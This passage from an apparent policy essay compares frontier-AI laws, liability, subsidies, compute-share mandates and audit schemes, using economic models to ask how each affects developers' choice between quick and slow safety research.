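A rule that applies to every company also keeps a delay from shrinking a developer's lead. If the law makes all developers wait ten weeks, one with a 26-week lead still has a 26-week lead afterward, though it loses ten weeks of sales in the near term. A patent that started at sale would similarly protect a drug company, because time spent on testing would no longer shorten its period of exclusive sales.

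The AI laws below mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their plans and report serious incidents. None of them requires a fixed testing period of this kind.

| Law | Main duties for leading developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most advanced models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
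| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with a new state office to oversee developers | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
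| Federal FRONTIER Act | Publish transparency reports, report incidents, and undergo independent checks | A bill, with no House vote by mid-September 2026 |

The EU has the strongest powers of these. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission can now demand documents, access models for testing, and order a company to correct a problem. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed its code of practice, and that its AI Office has held technical talks with companies about how they assess risk.

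Enforcement will depend heavily on staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office with few experts may prefer measures it can check quickly, which would add to the bias towards short rounds. Access to companies' own test records would help, since checking a slow study takes less time than repeating it.

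California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier AI laws. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law. New York also requires developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models across the country.

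Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that the auditors will check whether companies follow their own standards. A developer that promises an eight-week study and runs a four-week one could fail its audit, while one that promises only automated tests could pass. The law could therefore discourage companies from promising slow work. Publishing the frameworks works against this, since customers and journalists can see who promises less, and a legislature could later turn the better promises into minimum requirements.

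The federal FRONTIER Act would have the government license the independent organisations that verify the largest developers' work, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so it could replace the state requirements before Illinois's audits begin.

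Lawmakers could also borrow the confirmatory trial from drug regulation. A developer could release a model based on quick tests only if a slower study was already under way. Confirmatory drug trials finished much sooner when they had started before accelerated approval. This rule would suit models that a company hosts itself, because the company can still add safeguards when the results arrive. It would be much less useful for models that people can download.

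### Making harm expensive

Fines and lawsuits leave the choice of safety measure to the developer. This is an advantage if the developer knows more than the government about which measures work. But liability can drive out useful products. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led some US manufacturers to leave the market, and in 1986 Congress moved most claims about childhood vaccines into a compensation scheme.

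Tsoy compares fines, minimum standards and subsidies in the model of an AI provider that serves competing firms. Raising fines for accidents has the same effect as raising *b*, the penalty for imperfect training. As long as the firms add safety examples of their own, the total amount of safety training is proportional to

(*b* / λ)^(1/(1 + β)),

where λ is what one of a firm's own examples costs and β reflects how quickly accidents fall as training data grows. If β is 1, doubling the penalty raises the total by about 41 percent. All of the increase comes from the firms, because in this case the provider's own investment doesn't depend on the penalty.

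The effect of a subsidy depends just as much on who receives it. If the firms add their own examples, a subsidy to the provider makes the provider buy more, but the firms then buy less and the total stays the same. Halving the firms' costs instead would raise the total by 41 percent. If the provider does all the safety training, only a subsidy to the provider helps.

In this model, a minimum standard for the provider or the firms never lowers total safety investment, and it has no effect if it is below what they would do anyway. A very strict standard can make the firms give up the AI model or the provider leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic when tests are unreliable.

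Liability works especially poorly for catastrophes, which Tsoy leaves out, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cause $1 trillion in damage. The measure is worth $1 billion to the public. A company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 billion saves only $100 million in expected payments, so it wouldn't adopt the measure. Compulsory insurance could increase what victims receive, but few insurers would cover the full amount.

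A fine also has to be large enough to matter. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Josh You estimates that Anthropic was spending more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so one violation would add less than 1 percent to its costs. The EU allows larger fines, up to €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion.

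Most penalties in these laws are for breaking rules, whether or not anyone is harmed. Liability for harm may soon broaden. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member countries must put into effect by 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require victims to prove that the maker was careless. The Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies. Slow harms such as lost skills will remain hard to bring to court, because it may take years to show that a particular model caused them.

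### Reserving computing power for safety

A government could also require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests at least 25 percent for safety research and 70 percent for serving customers, which would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. That would be far more safety research than Anthropic's 6 percent, which was a share of R&D compute alone.

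Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models what such an increase might achieve. The model covers an 18-month period that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. In the model, without new rules, the developer uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, and the chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this period is 75 percent.

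Extra computing power for safety has diminishing returns. If *s* is the safety share, safety knowledge grows at

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

times its original speed. Raising the share from 5 to 14.8 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent. Half of the original progress needs no dedicated computing power at all, because the company also learns from watching the models it has already deployed.

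The table shows Gan's results when the extra computing power comes from customers, who give up about 2.1 months' worth of their normal service.

| Rule | Share of computing power for safety | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| One change | 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

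Starting early helps because each discovery reduces all the risk that comes after it. Customers also lose less, since the company has fewer chips and weaker models at the beginning. If the original chance of catastrophe is 25 percent, the best rule lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases the rule roughly halves the cumulative hazard, which is the risk summed over the whole period.

These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan also assumes that there is only one developer, that a regulator can observe and control its use of computing power, and that the danger ends after the 18 months. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, the same computing power would prevent less harm.

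In Gan's model, when a lot of safety progress happens without dedicated computing power, giving safety research more chips adds little. Taking chips from capability research becomes more attractive because it gives that progress more time. The model doesn't distinguish quick experiments from slow ones, but the same should be true if safety teams are mostly waiting for long studies to finish.

Foreign competitors could weaken any slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country and a follower, with an 80 percent chance of a global catastrophe if both race. Requiring 25 percent for safety and limiting capability research to 5 percent lowers this to 41 percent. A monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that companies may use only older models for research both lower the risk from the leader when the follower is left out, but they raise the global risk to 97 and 87 percent, respectively,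 when the follower races. A minimum share for safety therefore looks better than these two policies in this model, but the result depends on how quickly the follower can catch up.

### Stopping companies from relabelling their work

A company that has to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety could relabel some of its capability research as safety research. The audited disclosures that Dean and Larsen propose would rely on records meant to make this harder. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it used, and its code and data. AI tools and people would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks.

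One proposal lists mislabelled capability research among the most worrying attacks, partly because it can happen without anyone deciding to lie. A team that needs chips has a reason to describe an ambiguous project as safety work. Under the proposal, companies would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects, which would catch large abuses. If a tenth of the computing power in the sampled category were mislabelled, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent. In either case, someone would still have to recognise the project from its description.

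Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to documents where false statements carry heavier penalties, such as financial reports. They expect the move would also make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully. This level of disclosure is still a proposal.

The AI Futures Project would deal with relabelling by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety work. A company that used its safety computing power to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The regulator would only have to check that the company had published the work. The project suggests starting at 5 percent of computing power, which would do little damage even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raising the share if the work proved useful.

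Publication could discourage slow measures, though. Publishing a full-scale pretraining experiment would reveal more about how a company builds its models than publishing a test of a filter, so a company might choose the filter to protect its secrets. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve some exceptions to publication, which would be especially important for pretraining research.

In the longer term, the AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on each company's total risk, as estimated by outside experts. Companies could then choose any measures that kept them below the limit. But the project acknowledges that such a limit may not do enough to encourage long-term safety research. A developer that has to meet a monthly target has a reason to choose measures that work within a month.

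### Which policies act on iteration cost?

Weitzman's index shows how differently these policies can affect a developer's choice. In the earlier example, where a working measure was worth $10 million, post-training had an index of $8.7 million, so the developer would try pretraining first only if its index were higher.

| Change to the pretraining attempt | Index |
|---|---|
| None ($2.5 million and ten weeks) | $2.4 million |
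| The cycle falls to one week | $3.6 million |
| The government pays the whole cost | $7.9 million |
| The cost falls to $100,000 and the cycle to four weeks | $8.8 million |
| The developer earns an extra $8 million if it works | $8.8 million |

Even a full subsidy isn't enough here, because the developer still has to wait ten weeks. A minimum safety share lets the safety team run large experiments without competing with capability research for chips, but the experiments take just as long. Validated tests on small models could reduce both cost and time.

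Rewards, fines and liability don't change the cost or length of a round. They address the separate problem that developers gain too little from preventing harm to other people. If they raise the value of every working measure equally, they may lead to more safety work without changing which measure comes first. In the example, doubling the value to $20 million would raise the index to $18.1 million for post-training but only $10.4 million for pretraining. To change the order, a government would have to reward the slow measure specifically.

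Changing the order isn't always an improvement. If both measures prevented the same amount of harm, then at a cost of $2.5 million, even a public that discounted the wait by only 0.1 percent a week would want the developer to try post-training first. A subsidy moves that cost to taxpayers, while a better small-scale test reduces it. The case for a subsidy is therefore strongest when the slow measure would prevent harm that the quick one can't.

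Testing requirements and audits don't reduce iteration cost and may raise it. They make developers do slow work they would otherwise skip, and a rule that applies to every developer reduces the pressure from competitors. But a government that requires a particular slow measure needs to know that the measure is worth the delay, and nobody has yet run the large experiments needed to find this out for most pretraining measures.
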